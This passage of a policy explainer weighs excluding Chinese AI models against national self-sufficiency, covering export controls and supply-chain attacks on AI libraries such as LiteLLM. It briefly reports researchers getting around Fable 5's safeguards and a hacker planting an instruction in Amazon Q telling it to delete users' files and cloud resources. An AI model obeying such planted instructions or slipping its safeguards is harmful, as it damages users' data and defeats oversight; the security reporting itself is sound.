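| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | All federal computer systems | All models from "foreign adversary" countries, so also weights |
| South Korea (February 2025) | Computers of the foreign, trade and defence ministries | The hosted service |
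| Australia (February 2025) | Government systems and devices | The app and web services |
| Italy (January 2025) | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | The app and hosted service |

The DHS order is the hardest to interpret. Issued under a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security, it requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, unless CISA grants an exception. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase seems to include an assistant that runs on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, but The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), from an automated news site, points out that the word "weights" never appears in the order. It is also unclear whether the order covers a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Most of the risks that DHS lists, such as the transfer of personal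 data to Chinese servers, come from the app and the hosted service.

The order does not bind private companies or individuals in general, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It probably does bind companies that sell to the government. The first public order under the same law barred contractors from supplying the software company Acronis's products to the agencies concerned, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

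The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, as recorded in AGORA, is narrower. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for removing the application, with exceptions for research and national security. An analyst studying DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine would probably not need an exception.

Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would go much further by covering every model from foreign adversaries, which include China and Russia. In a statement on the DHS order, he presented the bill as the next step (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Until it passes, a civilian agency that removes DeepSeek can usually replace it with Qwen or Kimi, although the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse their developers of the same thing.

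### Objections and replies

The First Amendment is an obstacle to a general ban in the United States. It protects publishing and reading as well as speaking, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on receiving communist propaganda by mail from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment also protects computer source code. Whether it protects model weights is less clear, because nobody reads them for what they express, but a law against publishing or downloading them would certainly be challenged in court.

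Defenders of a ban can point to *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or see it banned. The Court relied mainly on the owner's access to American users' data. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app but poorly to a downloaded model file, which sends no data to anyone. The government has much more freedom to choose the software it buys and runs itself, which helps explain why American measures have concentrated on public systems.

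Critics also find the comparison with Huawei misleading. A telephone network needs its supplier's updates and engineers for years, so the supplier keeps access to it. A weights file needs neither and stays the same until its user changes it. Supporters can reply that most users download newer versions and increasingly let models write code and use other software, so any hidden fault could do more damage.

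Enforcement is difficult because derivatives can hide their origin, which is also what alarms the House chairmen. A rule against Chinese models would miss many of these derivatives and mostly burden companies that keep honest records. The committees propose requiring those records first, through the bill of materials. A contractor that lied about its models would then at least risk a penalty, although it might not know the ancestry of a model it bought from someone else.

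A rule may also exclude more than its drafters intend. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that a draft federal contract clause might shut out open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The committees concede in their findings that the lack of a cheap American substitute is a problem. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies on their own will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. Some members of Congress therefore want to begin by increasing the supply of American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such a law would avoid most of the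 constitutional difficulty, but its success would depend on American developers matching Chinese prices.

### What exclusion assumes

Someone who accepts this case is relying on several factual claims, and some of them matter more for weights than for apps:

- The Chinese government could get a developer to alter a model against foreign users, and would think it worth the risk of discovery.
- An alteration of that kind would survive fine-tuning and compression, and would escape the tests that a careful buyer runs.
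- Chinese models differ from other models of similar ability in ways that matter for the work they do.
- Buyers and inspectors can tell which products contain a Chinese model, including one that somebody has renamed or merged with others.
- Replacing a model after a crisis would cost much more than avoiding it now.
- The replacements are safer, and good and cheap enough that companies will use them.

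## The case for national and regional self-sufficiency

A buyer who refuses Chinese models still depends on other suppliers. Any of them may cut off access, raise its prices or change its licence, and a supplier in a friendly country can do this as easily as one in a rival state. Advocates of national or regional self-sufficiency treat this as the main danger and want a fallback supply at home or among close partners.

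Seeking self-sufficiency can lead to different choices from excluding models by origin. A French ministry that feared sabotage would start by removing Qwen, while one that feared losing access might keep Qwen, whose weights it already has on disk, and worry more about a closed American model that runs only in its developer's data centres. In the United States the two positions often lead to the same policy, since a domestic model is also a non-Chinese one, but for the insurer in Dublin, American and Chinese models are both foreign.

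### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

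According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the order came as a private "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule, so customers had no warning. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

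The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still talking to the government about wider access for its international partners.

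OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners in June, after talks with officials. Nextgov does not mention a government order, and OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the norm. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to some frontier models for up to 30 days. Neither the limited release nor the scheme bans foreign users.

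Supporters of self-sufficiency can fairly cite the June order as proof that Washington will cut off allies without notice. Schneider's newsletter includes another outlet's complaint that Canadians could not use the models while American chips still reached China through loopholes. But companies running downloaded weights kept access to their models that June, wherever the weights came from, so the order is a better argument for keeping one's own copy of a model than for building one domestically.

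### China's talks and the October draft

In June 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce began talks with the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to their best models. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, summarising a Reuters report, says that the plans covered both open-weight and closed models, including some not yet released. Reuters' sources cautioned that officials had not made a decision and that any limits might apply only to future models.

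The Financial Times then reported a more specific proposal, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Foreigners would keep online access to the most advanced Chinese models but could no longer download the weights. This would make them more vulnerable to a cut-off, since online access is easier to withdraw than downloaded weights. Chinese companies reportedly objected that tighter controls would limit adoption of their models abroad.

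The ministry's formal proposal of 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or to technology already public through open-source releases. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

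ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays more detail from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. China would ban exports of large models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". The catalogue also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by capability. Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, so a developer could report a release and export it at once. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this.

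Only the duty to register certain technology transfers took effect on 16 October. The controls were proposals, open for comment until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai meanwhile made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public.

China has discussed a cut-off but has so far proposed only automatic licensing, which is much weaker. The risk for foreign users is that once Beijing has a register of exporters and a list of controlled models, it can make approval slower or conditional without passing a new law.

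### Licences that change without a government

Companies can restrict supply on their own. The House report of November 2026 notes that some newer Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. The American company Meta did this earlier, in its 2023 licence for Llama 2, which required a separate agreement from any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users. The terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, grant no rights to companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that others build with the model. The Dublin insurer could easily find a copy of Llama 4 but has no licence to run it.

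A stricter licence usually applies only to new releases. Under common open-source licences, people who already have a version can keep using and developing it. Any competent team can read and repair a library. A model is much harder to develop further, because a user who has the weights but not the training data, the computing power or the developer's staff can adapt the model but will struggle to produce its successor. This is the main reason supporters want a domestic organisation that can train models, rather than just an archive of them.

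### What the programmes have produced

China has gone furthest toward self-sufficiency. Besides ModelScope, it has Gitee, a service for sharing code, and its five-year plan for 2021–2025 was the first of its plans to promote open source. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and that wide use helps them improve the next version. By March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

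The European Union has concentrated on computing power. In April 2025 the European Commission set out a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In January 2026 it also began consulting on an open-source strategy, citing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers as a reason. Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models is Mistral, a private company in Paris. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as The Next Web reported.

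India, a lower-middle-income country, has its own AI programme. In 2024 its government approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, much of it for shared computing power, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model. Sarvam's first large release after that, Sarvam-M, was a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. In February 2026 the company presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

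In the United States, the main results have come from companies. The bill to promote American open models was still moving through Congress when The Star covered it in September 2026. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and other long tasks. The table shows Amazon's (2026) published scores for Ergo, two Chinese open-weight models, Mistral Large 4 and three closed American models. Higher scores are better, and the last row is a rating like those used in chess.

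| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality (Amazon's own) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
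| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 15.8 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 63.5 | 68.8 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
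| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | 1615 | 1672 | 1498 | 1347 | 1783 | 1797 | 1570 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests. Ergo wins the other one and all three of Amazon's own tests. Amazon considers its tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training, but they consist of work from Amazon's businesses, which may favor a model that Amazon built. On AI SWE, Ergo costs $1.41 per task against Kimi's $1.58 and takes about two-thirds as long. Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall on an outside index of agent tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

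The House committees wrote in November that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Ergo weakens that finding considerably, at least for coding. Europe is further behind. Large 4 scores below Kimi on every row and below Ergo on all but one.

### The foreign parts of a domestic model

Critics of self-sufficiency point out that a model trained at home still relies on foreign components. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that companies can run Ergo with vLLM or SGLang, both international open-source projects. Such programs depend on thousands of other packages. The training text comes largely from the public web, which people in many countries wrote.

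Many "national" models also start from a foreign one, as Sarvam-M and most of the recent South Korean releases did. South Korea's government has tried to limit this. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from its competition to build a national model because Naver's entry used part of Alibaba's Qwen to process images.

Chips are the most serious gap for most countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Washington's stated concern is that chips sent there may end up in China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule has an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*,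 2026). An American cloud company in São Paulo may therefore receive chips without the licence that a Brazilian laboratory there would need. A domestic model programme in Brazil would reduce the country's dependence on foreign models but increase its need for foreign chips.

### Partial substitution as bargaining power

Most supporters of self-sufficiency accept that no country will replace everything, but argue that even a second-best substitute limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose the Dublin insurer gains €100,000 a year from a foreign model after paying for it, and would gain €80,000 from a European one. The insurer would leave the foreign supplier after a price increase of €20,000, whereas without the European model the supplier could add almost €100,000 before the insurer gave up on AI. If the foreign model were cut off completely, the insurer would lose €20,000 a year plus the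 expense of switching, instead of €100,000 a year.

Some experience with software fits this argument. In 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that many AI systems use, adopted a more restrictive licence. Developers from Amazon, Google and other firms built a rival, Valkey, from the last open version. A year later Redis offered an open-source licence again. The company may have had other reasons, but by then its customers could switch to Valkey. China's draft controls offer a weaker parallel, since lawyers who took part in the consultations said, according to ChinaTechNews, that many of the companies' concerns had shaped the published text.

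How much a substitute helps depends on the work. By Amazon's figures, a company that replaced Opus 5.5 with Ergo would lose nothing on the office tasks in AutomationBench-AA, but would lose about two-thirds of the successes on the tasks in Ultra Long Horizon. Bargaining power also matters less when a government cuts off supply for security reasons, because that government is not trying to keep a customer. A substitute still reduces the damage in that case, but only if the same government cannot stop it too, as the US government could with a European model on American cloud servers.

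Buyers can get some of the same protection without a national programme. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advises companies that use Chinese open models to keep a backup provider and avoid products that work with only one model family. This costs far less than training a model, but it works less well if several suppliers become unavailable together. In July 2026, the research firm Trivium China observed that Beijing was moving to limit which models leave China just as Washington was moving to limit which enter the United States.

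### Claims that evidence could test

| What supporters of self-sufficiency assume | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Governments or companies will cut off, reprice or relicense components that others rely on. | Restrictions stay brief, or apply only to a few closed models. |
| Stored copies lose their value quickly without new versions. | Users work well for years with old weights that they adapt themselves. |
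| A domestic developer can stay close enough to the leaders for companies to switch in a crisis. | The gap grows on the tasks that matter most. |
| The substitute would survive the same cut-off as the product it replaces. | It needs chips, cloud servers or base models from the same country. |
| A national programme protects users better than several foreign suppliers and a backup copy would. | Companies that spread their suppliers come through a cut-off equally well for less money. |
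| Separate national efforts leave enough people to maintain the libraries that all of them share. | Countries move maintainers and money to their own versions, and the common ones decay. |

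## Who attacks AI libraries, and how

In most of the attacks made public since 2022, the intruders took over somebody else's account or tampered with a build tool. Few attacks came from a library's own maintainers or from people working under their real nationality, so refusing contributors from certain countries would probably have done little to protect users. The public cases are much weaker evidence about undetected state operations, which supporters of exclusion fear most.

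### Four ways into a package

To publish a new version of a library, a maintainer sends the registry a password or a *token*, a long string that a program can use instead of a password. Many projects automate publishing with a *build pipeline*, a series of steps that tests, packages and uploads the code.

An attacker with stolen publishing credentials can upload a version that never appeared in the project's public code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that older PyPI tokens stay valid long enough for a thief to use one well after stealing it. Attackers can also take over the account itself. In 2022, one gained control of the Python package ctx by registering an expired domain name, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*.

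A project's build pipeline runs many tools from other projects. An attacker who compromises one of them can use it to read the project's credentials or change the package before the pipeline signs it.

An attacker can use *a look-alike name* without breaking into anything. They register a new package whose name resembles a popular one, or matches one that a company uses internally, and wait for people to install it by mistake. Most of the malware on PyPI arrives in new packages like these or in new packages that attackers persuade people to install. Users create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, too many for staff to review by hand.

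An attacker can become a *trusted maintainer* by doing useful work until the project grants them the right to publish, and then add harmful code. Or they can buy a project from its owner. A maintainer's nationality is directly relevant to the risk only in these cases, and only if users know it.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers used a compromised build tool and a stolen credential to tamper with LiteLLM, the gateway library in the Dublin insurer's chatbot. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for scanning software for known flaws.

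In late February an intruder exploited a badly configured step in Trivy's build pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. Projects that requested one of those versions of the scanner ran the attackers' copy, which collected passwords and then completed the scan with normal output.

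BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, ran the scanner Trivy in its pipeline as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why this was enough for BerriAI to lose control of the package. The pipeline always installed the latest version of Trivy. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, which the scanner did not need.

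The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both stole passwords and keys and could install a backdoor. The harmful code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. The code on GitHub stayed clean, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) points out that GitHub had no release matching 1.82.8.

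FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, discovered the attack by accident. A plug-in for the coding tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency on an engineer's computer. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed, and the engineer used Anthropic's Claude Code to find out why. Trend Micro believes the theft could have gone on for days or weeks without the bug.

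FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI and emailed the maintainers. Hijacked accounts soon filled a public warning on GitHub with comments, and someone using the project owner's account closed the warning as "not planned". PyPI, which received 13 reports from users, then quarantined the project so that nobody could download it. By 16:00 UTC, BerriAI and PyPI had deleted both versions. Several projects that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow and CrewAI, changed their settings the same day to avoid the bad releases.

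BerriAI replaced its credentials, paused new releases and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate. On 30 March it published a clean version from a new pipeline with isolated steps, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It also began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) and moving to short-lived publishing credentials. People using the official Docker image were not affected by the attack because it pins its components to fixed versions.

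### How many people installed it

Published accounts of the LiteLLM attack support both a 40-minute window and a three-hour one. Trend Micro says that users download LiteLLM 3.4 million times a day, or about 2,360 times a minute. At that rate, users would download it about 94,000 times in 40 minutes and about 425,000 times in three hours.

BerriAI said that PyPI quarantined the compromised LiteLLM releases after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, 2 hours 59 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's timeline says that the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and that the exposure lasted 2 hours 32 minutes. This timeline is the best evidence, because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It also fits Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, which puts the discovery at 11:48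 UTC. That was 69 minutes after the first upload, so the 40-minute figure must be wrong. As a precaution, BerriAI advised users to check everything installed before 16:00, which covered the period until the releases were deleted.

The download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in an assumed window of 46 minutes, as reported by Willison (2026), while PyPI counted over 119,000 in a longer window. The rates are closer, at roughly 1,000 downloads a minute in Hnyk's count and 800 in PyPI's.

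Both rates are far below 2,360 a minute, partly because many users had pinned an older version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. Many of those users probably hadn't chosen LiteLLM themselves but got it as a dependency of another package. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88% of them would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

The 119,000 counted downloads don't measure the number of victims. Automated tests inflate download counts for libraries as they do for models, and security firms and mirror sites download copies they never run. Some of the machines that did run the malware held no useful passwords. People who downloaded nothing could also be harmed, for example if a colleague's computer held the password to a shared database.

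SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimates the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK says these figures are a reconstruction of exposure and still need independent verification. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's entire campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. The LiteLLM attack was part of that campaign and cannot have had more victims than the whole, so either the two estimates measure different things or at least one is far off.

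### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October 2026 BerriAI's new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this release stole credentials and installed a backdoor, as the March versions had. It was available on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and as Docker images from 11:46 to 14:20, according to a Korean account, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Docker users had been safe in March, but this time the official images, including the one labelled "latest", contained the malware.

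In May, someone put a master key in a public code repository. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that this led to the theft of three GitHub tokens and then to the malicious release. BerriAI said in its first updates, parts of which it later corrected, that the attackers had found developers' tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server open to the internet. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages.

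The repairs made after March had focused on the pipeline. They stopped tools such as Trivy from reaching the publishing credentials, but someone with developers' tokens could still change the code, approve the change and let the pipeline publish it. BerriAI had also failed to find and revoke the leaked master key before the attackers used it.

This is a problem for people who want to keep the supply chain global and check every component, because the signature on 1.107.0 was genuine. BerriAI's own pipeline had made it. Signing could have helped users notice the March releases, which bypassed the normal process, but it could not have shown that a thief had approved the October one. According to LiteLLM, BerriAI has since replaced its image-signing key and moved to a method with no stored key. This makes the key harder to steal but does not by itself stop a thief from approving a release.

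Both attacks ended within hours, so waiting a few days to install the new versions would have avoided them. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions released within, say, the last three days. It advises users to combine this with a scanner so that urgent security updates still get through. A cooldown relies on someone else to install or inspect new versions first, as FutureSearch did unintentionally.

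### Finding out who did it

Trend Micro compared several explanations for the March attack and concluded, with moderate confidence, that TeamPCP was a small criminal team familiar with Western culture. The code contained English-language internet jokes, and the group seemed to attack whoever was vulnerable, with victims in the United States, China, Brazil and other countries. Some commentators confidently blamed North Korea instead. A careful intelligence service could have planted the jokes, so the jokes alone are weak evidence of who was responsible.

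Later arrests support Trend Micro's conclusion. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026. They face 14 charges between them, which a court has yet to decide. Private researchers traced one of the men through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026).

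TeamPCP's members may come from more than one country. A Google analyst told Krebs that the group is "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" without the structure of a normal criminal gang. In May 2026, after the code for its self-spreading malware, Shai-Hulud, appeared online, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. Entrants were scored by how often the packages they compromised were downloaded, which gave criminals anywhere a reason to attack the most popular ones.

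Australia is a close American ally, so none of the exclusion lists discussed earlier would cover the two suspects. The attackers also published with an American start-up's credentials rather than contributing to LiteLLM under their own names.

### Earlier attacks

Three older cases show the other routes.

Most researchers train models with PyTorch, a library whose experimental "nightly" versions needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer downloaded that copy instead. People who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received malware that copied their files and access keys. The malicious package was downloaded more than 2,000 times. A person claiming responsibility called it security research, although a demonstration would not have required taking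 strangers' keys. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the component and reserved a package name on PyPI.

XZ Utils is a compression tool found on most Linux systems, including many that run AI software. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share the work. He did, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could give its owner control of servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

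Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The patience and cost of the operation suggest a state, but it is unclear which one. The name sounds Chinese, some of the working hours fit eastern Europe, and an attacker can fake both. A rule against Chinese contributors might have caught Jia Tan, but only because of the name, and the attackers could just as easily have chosen a Canadian one.

Ultralytics makes widely used software for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a code change that made the company's build pipeline run hidden commands. The pipeline published versions that used customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The first of these versions stayed available for about twelve hours. Days later the attacker published two more malicious versions with an old PyPI token that Ultralytics had not revoked. Aqua and BerriAI later made similar mistakes with old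 credentials.

### AI-related attacks in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, when DeepSeek had just become famous, someone uploaded two packages to PyPI, "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", that stole passwords from developers looking for DeepSeek's software. PyPI removed them within about an hour, after roughly 200 downloads. DeepSeek had nothing to do with the packages, but a company that had banned DeepSeek would have had no reason to install them.

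That July a hacker inserted an instruction into Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version for several days before withdrawing it, and said that an error in the hacker's code had stopped the instruction from working.

TeamPCP's campaign spread beyond LiteLLM in 2026. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. On 11 May, attackers using a variant of Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, Mistral's own library for calling its models. European customers who had chosen Mistral to depend less on foreign suppliers were as exposed as anyone else who installed that version.

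Investigators connect malicious packages with North Korea more often than with any other state. The security company Sonatype attributed 234 malicious packages on npm and PyPI in the first half of 2025 to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. North Korean hackers often pose as recruiters and ask programmers to install a package as part of a job test. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests that many AI applications use, which were available for about three hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

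These operations are good evidence that states attack open-source software, but they do little to support excluding maintainers by nationality. The axios maintainer was a victim. A check on declared nationality would mostly exclude people who tell the truth, because North Koreans looking for remote programming jobs routinely claim to be American or European.

### When the maintainer's country was the concern

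Other warnings began with a maintainer's location or employer. In May 2025 the American security company Hunted Labs warned about easyjson, a library that converts data for programs written in the language Go, because its developers worked for VK. VK is a Russian internet company whose chief executive is under American and European sanctions. Hunted Labs found no harmful code in easyjson, but Kubernetes, the system that runs many companies' AI services, depended on it.

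Three months later the company issued a similar warning about fast-glob, a file-finding tool that JavaScript projects download more than 70 million times a week. It appeared in over 30 software packages approved for the US Defense Department. Its only maintainer lived in Russia and worked for the Russian company Yandex. Hunted Labs again found no harmful code and no link to a hostile group, and the maintainer said nobody had ever asked him to tamper with the software.

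Hunted Labs worried that Russian authorities could pressure either project's developers in the future. A sole maintainer is also a risk in any country, because an attacker needs to take over only one account.

A change of owner led to harm at polyfill.io, which supplied code that helped old browsers display modern websites. Funnull, a company based in the Philippines with a Chinese administrator, bought it in February 2024. In June, researchers found that it was redirecting some visitors from over 100,000 websites to gambling and scam pages. The US Treasury later sanctioned Funnull for supporting online fraud. A rule about ownership could have protected websites that noticed the sale, although the motive seems to have been money rather than espionage.

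In a comparable case in March 2022, an American developer protesting the invasion of Ukraine added code to his own popular package, node-ipc, that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. A Russian company that had refused to use packages maintained by Americans would have avoided the damage.

### Whether exclusion would have helped

The last column of the table asks whether users could have avoided the attack by refusing contributors or owners from rival states.

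| Case | Actor | Route | Time to discovery | Would exclusion by origin have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| node-ipc (2022) | Its American maintainer | Trusted maintainer | About a day | Yes, for Russian users who excluded Americans |
| PyTorch nightly (2022) | Unidentified; claimed to be a researcher | Look-alike name | 5 days | No |
| XZ Utils (2024) | "Jia Tan"; possibly a state | Trusted maintainer | 5 weeks after the first bad release | Only if the false identity fell under the rule |
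| polyfill.io (2024) | Funnull | Purchase of the project | About 4 months after the sale | Possibly, for users who noticed the sale |
| Ultralytics (2024) | Unidentified | Build pipeline, then an old token | About 12 hours | No |
| DeepSeek look-alikes (2025) | Unidentified | Look-alike name | Within about an hour | Only by chance |
| Amazon Q (2025) | Unidentified hacker | Build pipeline | Several days | No |
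| LiteLLM (March 2026) | TeamPCP; two suspects charged in Australia | Build tool, then a stolen token | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report | No |
| axios (2026) | North Korean group, according to Google | Stolen maintainer account | Removed after about 3 hours | No |
| LiteLLM (October 2026) | Unidentified | Stolen developer tokens | Removed from PyPI after 1 hour 44 minutes | No |

The table includes the best-known attacks, but it is too small a sample for a meaningful percentage. It suggests that better protection of accounts and pipelines would have stopped more of these attacks than a nationality rule would have.

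### What the public cases leave out

Public lists of attacks include only those that somebody noticed, often by luck. People found the LiteLLM backdoor because a bug crashed a computer, and the XZ backdoor because a login was slow. Without those clues, both might have remained in use for much longer.

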